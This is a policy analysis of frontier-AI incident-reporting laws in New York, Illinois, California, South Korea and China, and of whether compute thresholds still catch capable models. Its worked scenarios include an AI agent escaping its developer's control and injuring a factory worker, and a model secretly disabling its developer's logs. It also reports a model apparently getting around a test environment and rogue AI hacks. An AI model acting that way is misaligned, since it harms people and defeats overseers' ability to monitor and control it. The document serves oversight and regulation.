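| | Signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Critical harm, or an event showing an increased risk of it | California's four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Who must report | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers |
| Distilled models | Covered if their computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
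| Recipient | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million, for large frontier developers only |

The December text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), closely followed the bill that Newsom vetoed in California. It listed nearly the same kinds of "safety incident", such as theft of model weights, and required developers to report them if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. If spies had copied a model's weights, the developer would probably have had to report the theft within 72 hours. Under the amended act, as in California, developers do not have to report the theft alone.

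Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can cheaply produce a model almost as capable as an expensive one. The December version's clause on distilled models covered those trained on a frontier model's outputs if their own computing cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the usual threshold of 10^26. Without this clause, the law probably covers a distilled model only if its own training exceeds that threshold. If a distilled model below the threshold escaped its developer's control and injured someone, the developer would not have to tell New York.

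The amendment also requires incident reports from some developers that the December version did not cover, such as one whose only large run took just over 10^26 operations and cost about $70 million. However, New York, like California, can fine only large frontier developers for failing to report. A start-up with little revenue that had spent $200 million training a frontier model could have faced a $10 million fine under the December version but now faces none.

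### The words that start the clock

Under the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026), a developer must give notice within 72 hours of "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

The second trigger matters because a company controls when it makes a determination. Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes, mentioned only the determination. Under that wording, a company could have delayed its report by prolonging its investigation. The final text kept the reasonable-belief trigger from the December version.

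The word "or" still leaves some room for argument about when the 72 hours start, but the better reading is that they start at the reasonable belief or the determination, whichever comes first. If engineers had strong evidence of an incident on a Monday and the company's safety committee made its determination the following Monday, the company could claim that it had 72 hours from the committee's decision to report. But a reasonable belief nearly always comes before a determination, so on that reading the reasonable-belief trigger would have almost no effect. A guide in the National Law Review similarly advises companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation.

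The act also does not specify whose knowledge counts, so a company might argue that an engineer's suspicion was not yet the company's belief. The guide recommends recording when staff learned the relevant facts, who assessed them and when the company decided whether to report. Such records would help an honest company defend its timing, and would help the state prove that a report was late.

New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for warning an authority, such as the police, of imminent danger. The rule does not cover most events that are dangerous but have not yet hurt anyone. A developer that gives this warning must still send New York's 72-hour report.

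The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". If a developer trained a model in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco used it, an incident involving that model would not be reportable in New York, but it could be if a few employees in Manhattan also used the model.

### What registration reveals

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of supervision. The RAISE Act does not let officials reject a developer on the grounds that its models are dangerous, although these requirements look a bit like a license.

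The statement covers the company's names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts, and its owners. A privately held company must list anyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the information changes materially.

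None of these items concerns a training run. The state learns from a registration that a company has trained, or begun to train, at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. This adds little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies that must register according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, though it would be informative if a company had kept its first large run secret. If OpenAI registered in December and started a run ten times the threshold in February, it would not have to update its statement. New York might first learn of the model from a later summary of internal risk or from the public report due at the model's release.

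State officials could also try to require developers to report the size and dates of planned training runs. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the act allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. A developer might object that the legislature intended registration to identify companies and their owners, but the rulemaking power is broad enough to give the state a decent case.

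The state will publish a list of registered developers, without their contact details, so a rival or journalist could notice that a company was missing. A developer that does not register risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The Attorney General might also be able to seek up to $1 million by arguing that the statement is a document the company had to send. A state spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how New York would enforce registration.

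### The supervising office and the Attorney General

The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), sits within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and already receives their reports of cybersecurity incidents. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that Hochul had just announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

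DIGIT must also provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The required report is as short as California's, and updates are likewise optional. DIGIT could change this too, because the act lists post-incident information as an example of what new rules might cover. For instance, DIGIT could require developers to explain what caused an incident and how they fixed it.

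Large frontier developers must send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the National Law Review's guide, the summaries are due within 30 days after each calendar quarter. A developer can propose another reasonable schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule and only has to inform the state.

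These summaries matter partly because New York has also set up a research center at Binghamton University to test AI models. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, and says the RAISE Act will not fix this for unreleased models. That is mostly right, but the summaries will give DIGIT some confidential information about unreleased models. DIGIT can share it with other government bodies, which might include a center at a state university.

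New York also improved on California's rule for federal standards. If DIGIT lets developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, they must send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when they send it to federal authorities. California might have to ask federal officials for the reports.

DIGIT can impose the daily penalties for failing to register, but only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to report an incident. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead this work. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says the unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, and that it was still hiring lawyers.

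Under this division of work, DIGIT has to consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General but may decide not to. If a report arrived three weeks late, the lawyers who could act on it might not find out. They would have even less to go on if the developer never reported the incident. In September, James's office urged AI workers to come forward with information about dangerous and potentially illegal activity. But unlike the California and Illinois laws, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so those workers would have to rely on other laws.

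### Illinois's reporting duty

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's formal name is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Illinois requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security within 72 hours of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Illinois left out New York's other trigger, a determination that an incident has occurred, so a developer has no argument for counting the 72 hours from the end of its investigation. The Attorney General's office, which can sue, receives every report directly and can see when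 it arrived.

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in the other two states. The penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and again apply only to large frontier developers.

Illinois also copied New York's registration system, including the $1,000 daily penalty, but requires developers to renew their statements every year. Developers must publish a safety framework under the Illinois law starting in January 2028, a year after the reporting duty begins.

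Illinois protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the state. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and monthly updates on its investigation. These employees are the most likely to know of an incident their company has not reported.

### Could the audits find an unreported incident?

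A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents.

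Illinois's SB 315 requires an auditor to check a developer's compliance with Section 10, which covers the safety framework, public reports on models, summaries of internal risk, and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so the audit does not have to cover it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on whether a developer has substantially complied with the act.

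An auditor could still find an incident that the developer failed to report, because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a safety team will review every case in which a model turns off its own logs. An auditor checking compliance would probably ask for the team's records, which might include a case of deception that met the legal definition of a critical safety incident but that nobody reported.

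The auditor's duty would then be less clear, because it depends on what the developer promised in its framework. If the developer promised to report incidents to the state on time, the missing report would break that promise, and the auditor would have to describe the breach if it was material. If the developer promised only an internal review, the auditor could conclude that it had complied with Section 10, so a developer can narrow the audit by promising less.

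Legislators seem to have wanted the audits to cover incident reporting. Under Section 17, a developer can follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois act only if that standard requires independent audits of incident reporting, with requirements at least substantially equivalent to the act's own. That condition makes little sense if the act's own audits exclude incident reporting. A reference to Section 15 in the audit clause would fix the problem.

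The state may also have trouble learning what an auditor found. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company could plausibly cite cybersecurity to redact an account of a break-in, though it would have to describe the nature of the redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow.

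The audits will also come too late to be much of a check on developers in the law's first year. Illinois law does not require developers to follow a framework in 2027, and the act sets no deadline for completing the first audit. An incident that a developer hid in May 2027 might never fall within the scope of an audit.

### One incident in three states

Suppose a large frontier developer sells an AI agent throughout the United States. On Thursday, March 4, 2027, the agent escapes the developer's control, restarts factory machinery and injures a worker. At 10 a.m. on Friday, the developer's engineers trace the commands to their model and find that it still has access to the machinery. An internal review confirms their conclusion the following Wednesday.

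This is a loss of control that causes bodily injury, so it is reportable in all three states.

| Deadline in 2027 | Whom the developer must tell | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, March 6, 10 a.m. | An appropriate authority, such as the local police | All three |
| Monday, March 8, 10 a.m. | DIGIT | New York |
| Monday, March 8, 10 a.m. | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Illinois Attorney General | Illinois |
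| Saturday, March 20 | Cal OES | California |

One warning to the police would probably satisfy all three 24-hour rules. The reports to New York and Illinois are due two days before the internal review ends, and the weekend takes up most of the 72 hours. A company with no one on duty on Saturdays to decide whether an event is reportable could easily miss the deadline. California's deadline could be as late as March 25 if the developer "discovered" the incident only when the review confirmed it.

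Mondaq describes the RAISE Act as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state laws with federal legislation. That criticism is partly valid for registration and audits, but much less so for incident reports. All three states require the same basic facts, so the developer could send almost the same page to all four offices on March 8. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard for incident reporting. In practice, developers will probably report to California within 72 hours too, because a company that has already told New York and Illinois gains little by delaying its report to Cal OES.

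A developer that filed none of the required incident reports could be fined up to $1 million in each of three states, or $3 million in total. For a second unreported incident, the maximum total would rise to $7 million, because New York and Illinois each allow fines of up to $3 million for later violations. New York's December version would have allowed a $10 million fine for the first unreported incident alone.

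## Reporting duties in South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same compute threshold as the three American states, 10^26 operations. It took effect on January 22, 2026, three weeks after California's law. China has no reporting duty based on training compute. Its officials learn about a model mainly when a company wants to offer it to the public. They learn about incidents mainly through a general cybersecurity rule with reporting deadlines as short as one hour.

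### Which models the Korean law covers

Article 32 of the Act, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates as the "Obligation to ensure artificial intelligence safety", covers only AI that meets three conditions in the Act's enforcement decree. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, lists them:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations in total
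- its developer built and operates it with the most advanced AI technology
- it could do serious and widespread harm to people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights

Crossing the compute threshold in the EU creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut, whereas in Korea it is only one of three conditions, and the other two leave a lot of room for argument. A developer whose model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could claim that the technology was no longer the most advanced, or that its safeguards kept the risk from being widespread.

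In August 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT consulted on a draft notice that would detail how Article 32 applies. Under the draft, fine-tuning and data pre-processing count toward the total, but a developer may exclude computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's capabilities. A company that pushes someone else's model over the threshold through a "substantial modification" takes on all the duties. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another uses 1.5 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. The second company could then become responsible for the whole model, although it used only a sixth of the original compute. Under the EU's one-third test, it would probably have no duties.

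BSA objects that the second company would have to assess risks from a training process it never saw, while the original developer would have no obligations. The objection is fair, although the draft does close a gap that the EU's test leaves open.

### Whether any model qualifies

When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026) reports a social media post in which Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung described AI at around 10^26 operations as superintelligence that even the leading companies had not reached. He said the duty existed in case such AI arrived suddenly.

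This is hard to reconcile with the price of such a run, which Heim and Koessler estimate at about $70 million, or with New York's registration rule, which uses the same threshold and covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials may still say that no model qualifies, but by now they would probably have to base that on the two vaguer conditions.

### What a developer must send to the ministry

A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the minister. Legislators had in mind that a highly advanced AI might escape control, according to the newspaper 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. BSA's account of the draft notice gives deadlines for incident reports but none for submitting the results. Unless the ministry sets one, a developer could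 plausibly send its first results well after releasing the model.

The draft would require a company to report each incident three times. The first report is due within 24 hours of the company becoming aware of the incident. The second, on the company's initial response, is due within seven days of the first report, and the third is due within 15 days of the first. The third report must explain the cause, the scale of the harm, what the company did about it and how it will prevent a repeat.

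If the AI agent that injured a factory worker in the previous section had done so in Korea, and the model met all three conditions, the company's first report would be due at 10 a.m. on Saturday, March 6, 2027. That is 24 hours after the engineers traced the commands to their model, and two days before New York's deadline in the original example. If the company used the full 24 hours, the second report would be due on March 13 and the last on March 21. The ministry would have an explanation of the cause about two weeks after the accident, whereas a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has up to 60 days after it resolves an incident to provide one.

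BSA calls 15 days impracticable for a full analysis and wants the final report "as soon as practicable" instead. A rushed explanation may indeed be wrong, but a fixed date for a provisional explanation, with updates afterwards, would be better than no date. BSA also wants the 24 hours to start only when a company has confirmed that a reportable incident occurred. That would give companies a reason to investigate slowly, a problem New York avoided with its reasonable-belief trigger.

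BSA also objects that the EU and California allow considerably longer than 24 hours. They do for most incidents, but 24 hours is not much shorter than the EU's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure incidents or New York's 72-hour deadline.

Under the draft, an incident is reportable if a malfunction or something similar turns a risk into actual harm, or seriously harms public safety. Risk means the likelihood and severity of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights. Under Korea's constitution, those rights include privacy and property, so a very wide range of harm is reportable. BSA fears that companies will file too many trivial reports, and warns that they might assess fewer risks so as to have fewer to report. The second concern seems overstated, because the draft's definition of risk also covers risks a company has not assessed. But a company that never looked for a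 risk may well fail to recognize it when it causes harm.

BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until a working group set up in March 2026 finishes reviewing the Act. The group is expected to consider whether total compute is still a suitable criterion and who should bear the duties. In November, 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* criticism that the Act still leaves responsibilities unclear and lacks adequate procedures for accidents in which an AI acts by itself.

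### A $20,000 fine, after a warning

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. The Korea Herald reports that the ministry first issues a corrective order and can fine a company only if it ignores the order. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that the minister can investigate a suspected failure to submit safety results. A developer could therefore withhold results until the ministry orders it to submit them, then comply and pay no fine. Even New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register would exceed South Korea's maximum after 21 days.

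Enforcement has barely begun because the government promised a grace period of at least a year. The Korea Herald wrote that there would be no investigations or sanctions during that time. The ministry's statement a day later, in ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026), made an exception for cases such as fatal accidents and serious human rights violations. The grace period cannot end before January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it.

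A foreign developer must appoint a representative in Korea if it has global revenue of 1 trillion won ($681 million), Korean sales of 10 billion won or a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google met these criteria in January 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The representative gives the ministry someone to send orders to.

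### China's filing before public release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilize people, as a general-purpose chatbot easily could, to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

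In practice, a company cannot launch until the regulator accepts its filing, so this is closer to a license than a notification duty. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes Chinese AI companies as facing a "licencing regime" and strict content controls. The assessment mostly covers training data and whether the service produces prohibited content. An official reading it would learn much more about how a chatbot answers political questions than about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

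Article 2 exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so training a model or using it internally does not trigger the filing.

The Interim Measures also require reporting after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty could cover a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb, but it is poorly suited to an agent that breaks into a computer because it concerns the content a model generates.

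### The rule that counts in hours

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures on September 11, 2025, and they took effect on November 1. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that the measures bind all network operators in China, including foreign ones. China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025) describes these operators as companies that build or run networks or provide online services in the country. This would include a company with a public chatbot.

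The rule sorts incidents into four grades: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. A leak of more than a million people's personal information or any theft of "important data" is at least relatively major, and the theft of "core data" is at least major, according to *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect*, a note by the law firm Mayer Brown republished on Mondaq.

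Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) gives these deadlines for incidents that are relatively major or worse.

| Who reports | First report | Onward report if the incident is major or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | To the department responsible for them and the police, within one hour | To the national CAC and police, within 30 minutes |
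| Other network operators | To the provincial CAC, within four hours | To the national CAC and other departments, within one hour |

If an ordinary company discovered a major incident at 9 a.m., it would have to notify the provincial office by 1 p.m., and Beijing would have to be notified by 2 p.m. A hospital or power company classed as critical infrastructure would have to report the incident by 10 a.m., and Beijing would have to be notified by 10:30 a.m.

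Lawyers disagree about whether the reporting deadlines apply to minor incidents. Latham & Watkins, in *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, reads them as applying to every grade, including "general". Mayer Brown and Morgan Lewis read them as starting at "relatively major", and the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, also refers to incidents that reach certain thresholds. The majority reading is more convincing, since grades would matter much less if companies had to report everything within hours.

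A report must contain eight elements, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*. Reporting late, reporting falsely or concealing an incident brings severe penalties if it leads to serious harm, but a company that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time may escape liability. This is a sensible incentive, because frightened staff with four hours to decide are more likely to report if doing so protects the company.

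### Which AI incidents the two countries would hear about

China's rule covers damage to networks, data and online services, and the company whose network is damaged must report it. The Korean draft instead covers harm to people from a malfunctioning AI. The Korean column below is for a model that meets all three of the Act's conditions.

| Incident | Korea's draft notice | China's cybersecurity rule |
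|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Probably not reportable, because the AI has not malfunctioned | Probably reportable within four hours, if the weights are important data |
| An agent escapes control and injures a factory worker | Reportable within 24 hours | Reportable only if a network also suffers enough damage, and then by the factory |
| An agent breaks into a shop's servers and copies two million customers' records | Probably reportable, as a violation of privacy | Reportable, but by the shop |
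| A model secretly turns off its developer's logs, and no harm follows | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| A chatbot tells a user how to make a poison, and the user kills someone | Arguable, because the model may have worked normally | Not reportable under this rule |

China's rule on stolen weights is probably stricter than the American state laws, which do not require developers to report a theft alone. This depends largely on whether weights count as "important data", which the CAC defines broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The weights of a leading model would arguably qualify.

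China's reporting rule may miss cases where a developer's agent attacks someone else's network. If an agent stole a shop's customer records, the shop would know about the theft but perhaps not that a model was responsible. The developer might know, but it would have no duty to report the attack if its own network was unharmed. The rule may not cover attacks abroad at all. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported researchers' claim that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026. No network in China seems to have been harmed, so there was probably nothing to report to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

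### China's 2026 measures on agents and large models

On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. In May, the CAC and two other agencies had issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. The Standard's account of the policy mentions no duty to tell the authorities when an agent misbehaves. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which could add such a duty.

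China's closest equivalent to a notice about a particular large model comes from export control. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The AI restrictions would cover core technology, including weights and source code, for models trained on important data that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. A ministry spokesperson said the aims included preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, The Straits Times reported.

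The proposal was open for comment for a month, but one part applied immediately. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, even if the export is already under way, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exports include selling or licensing the technology abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim register and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

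A parameter count is easy to check, and developers know it before training, as they do compute. But it is a poor measure of how much compute the run uses. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations if every parameter is active for each token, but 9 × 10^24 if only 100 billion are active. The register also leaves out much of what a safety regulator would want to know about, since it does not apply to models that stay in China. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, and many leading Chinese developers release their weights.

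### How much earlier a notice before training would come

Suppose a Chinese developer plans a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, trained on important data, for customers in China and Korea. Suppose also that China's draft export controls have become law and that the Korean ministry accepts that the model meets all three conditions.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What the authorities learn |
|---|---|---|
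| January 4 | The developer settles the design and reserves chips | Nothing. A rule like the EU's would require notice by January 18 |
| February 1 | Training starts | Nothing |
| April 12 | The running total passes 10^26 | Nothing |
| June 1 | Researchers start using the model internally | Nothing |
| August 2 | The developer files for a public launch in China | The CAC learns about the service, its training data and its content controls |
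| October 4 | The developer applies to run the model on servers in Korea | China's commerce ministry learns about the planned export |
| November 8 | The service opens in Korea | The science ministry is entitled to the results of the developer's safety work, by a date it has yet to fix |

A notice in January would contain far less than the August filing, perhaps only the developer's name and an estimate of compute. But it would arrive almost seven months earlier, before the two months when only the developer's staff were using the model. Officials could use that time to ask how the company was protecting the weights and what it would test for. If the developer never released the model, officials would receive only the January notice.

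China may eventually ask developers for information while a system is still in development. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports from November, describes planned safety standards that would apply from the development stage, and legislation that would cover computing power. The summary gives no timetable and does not indicate whether developers would have to announce a training run.

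## Whether compute thresholds still catch the most capable models

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is the threshold in South Korea and the three American states, so some of the world's most capable models do not count as frontier models under the state laws.

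Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a line saying that many of the models used "considerably less". In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several Claude Opus models fall below 10^26 and that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceed it.

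Other developers may use more compute. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家) says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures. But OpenAI has also improved its models without a larger training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Continuing the earlier trend would have required 10^27 operations.

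### Incidents involving models below the threshold

All four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws concern a frontier model. A company can therefore be a large frontier developer because of one model and have no duty to report an incident involving another model that is not a frontier model.

Suppose a company has trained model A with 2 × 10^26 operations and model B with 8 × 10^25. Model B is nearly as capable and cheaper to run, so most customers use it. If model A escapes the company's control and injures a factory worker, the company must report the incident to all three states. It does not have to report the same incident to any of them if model B causes it. The summaries of internal risk also do not cover model B. If the company had never trained model A, it would not be a frontier developer.

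Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic supported that threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

Model B would be at eight times the EU's threshold. Anthropic's disclosure is a much smaller problem for the EU, unless "considerably less" means less than a tenth.

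### Which operations count

The state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers in 2025 put training after pre-training, the main run, at 10% to 20% of the total. At 20%, a model whose pre-training took 8 × 10^25 operations reaches the 10^26 threshold. Counting the later stages would then matter only for models whose pre-training took between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If reinforcement learning grew to half the total, the range would start at 5 × 10^25.

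But this probably does not bring the Claude models back under the state laws. According to backslashN, McCandlish has clarified that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning.

Counting a teacher model's compute would make a bigger difference. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher with 500 billion active parameters. The teacher generates 20 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a student with 100 billion parameters on that text.

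| Compute | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Generating the text | 2 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 |

The first two rows add up to 3.2 × 10^25, less than a third of the American threshold. With the teacher's training, the total is about 2.3 × 10^26. The state laws probably leave out the teacher's training, and with good reason, since counting it would make every model that learned from that teacher a frontier model, including one small enough to run on a phone. New York's original clause on distilled models, which set a minimum of $5 million in computing costs, was more sensible. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, training this student would cost about $8.4 million.

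Ball and Ramakrishnan list other cases that a definition would have to settle. If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count as training? They also imagine a covered model discovering a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. They think these questions have answers, but that states could choose different ones.

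### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same level of capability. For a model that takes 10^26 operations today:

After one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

After two years: 10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

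At this rate, a developer could build an equally capable model below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would therefore keep models this capable above the threshold for about 15 more months, or about 25 if efficiency improved only threefold a year.

This calculation holds capability fixed, but developers usually want better models too. Ansari writes that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. If that continued from 10^26, the two trends would diverge quickly.

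| Time from now | Compute to match today's 10^26 model | Compute of a leading run |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the 10^26 threshold is meant to mark a certain level of danger, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, which is based on deaths and damage, supports lowering it. The EU Act compares models with the most advanced ones, and a threshold meant to pick those out should rise as the leading training runs grow.

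Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. If the EU had done so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk.

### What compute is still good for

The usual defense of compute thresholds still largely holds after Anthropic's disclosure. Developers can still easily calculate compute before training, and it still works as a first filter. A threshold that misses some models can still cover the companies that build them, and one training run above 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer.

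The most dangerous models may still need training runs of that size. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26 operations. He also guesses that the run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. McCandlish also regards compute as an important foundation of AI research.

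The case for compute thresholds is much weaker for incident reports than for training-run notices. Officials who want to hear about a model before it exists need a measure that is available in advance, such as compute. Once an incident happens, the developer can test the model itself, and somebody may already be hurt. There is little reason to make the duty to report an injury depend on how much compute was used to train the model. The states could still use compute to identify which developers are covered, then require them to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

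### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate companies according to their annual spending on AI research or computing. They argue that many of the risks come from a developer's overall activities, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets and guards against sabotage by insiders. They also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little compute to fall under SB 1047.

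A company knows what it spends on research, and its accountants already check the figures. Research spending is also a better test than revenue for a start-up that raises billions of dollars before selling anything. But a spending test would miss a company that trained a capable model cheaply, and it could cover a large firm that spends heavily on other kinds of AI. It also doesn't give officials the date of a training run, so a law would still need an event, such as the start of pre-training, to trigger each notice.

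A company test could also answer the main objection to a lower compute threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October, he had warned that a draft federal bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

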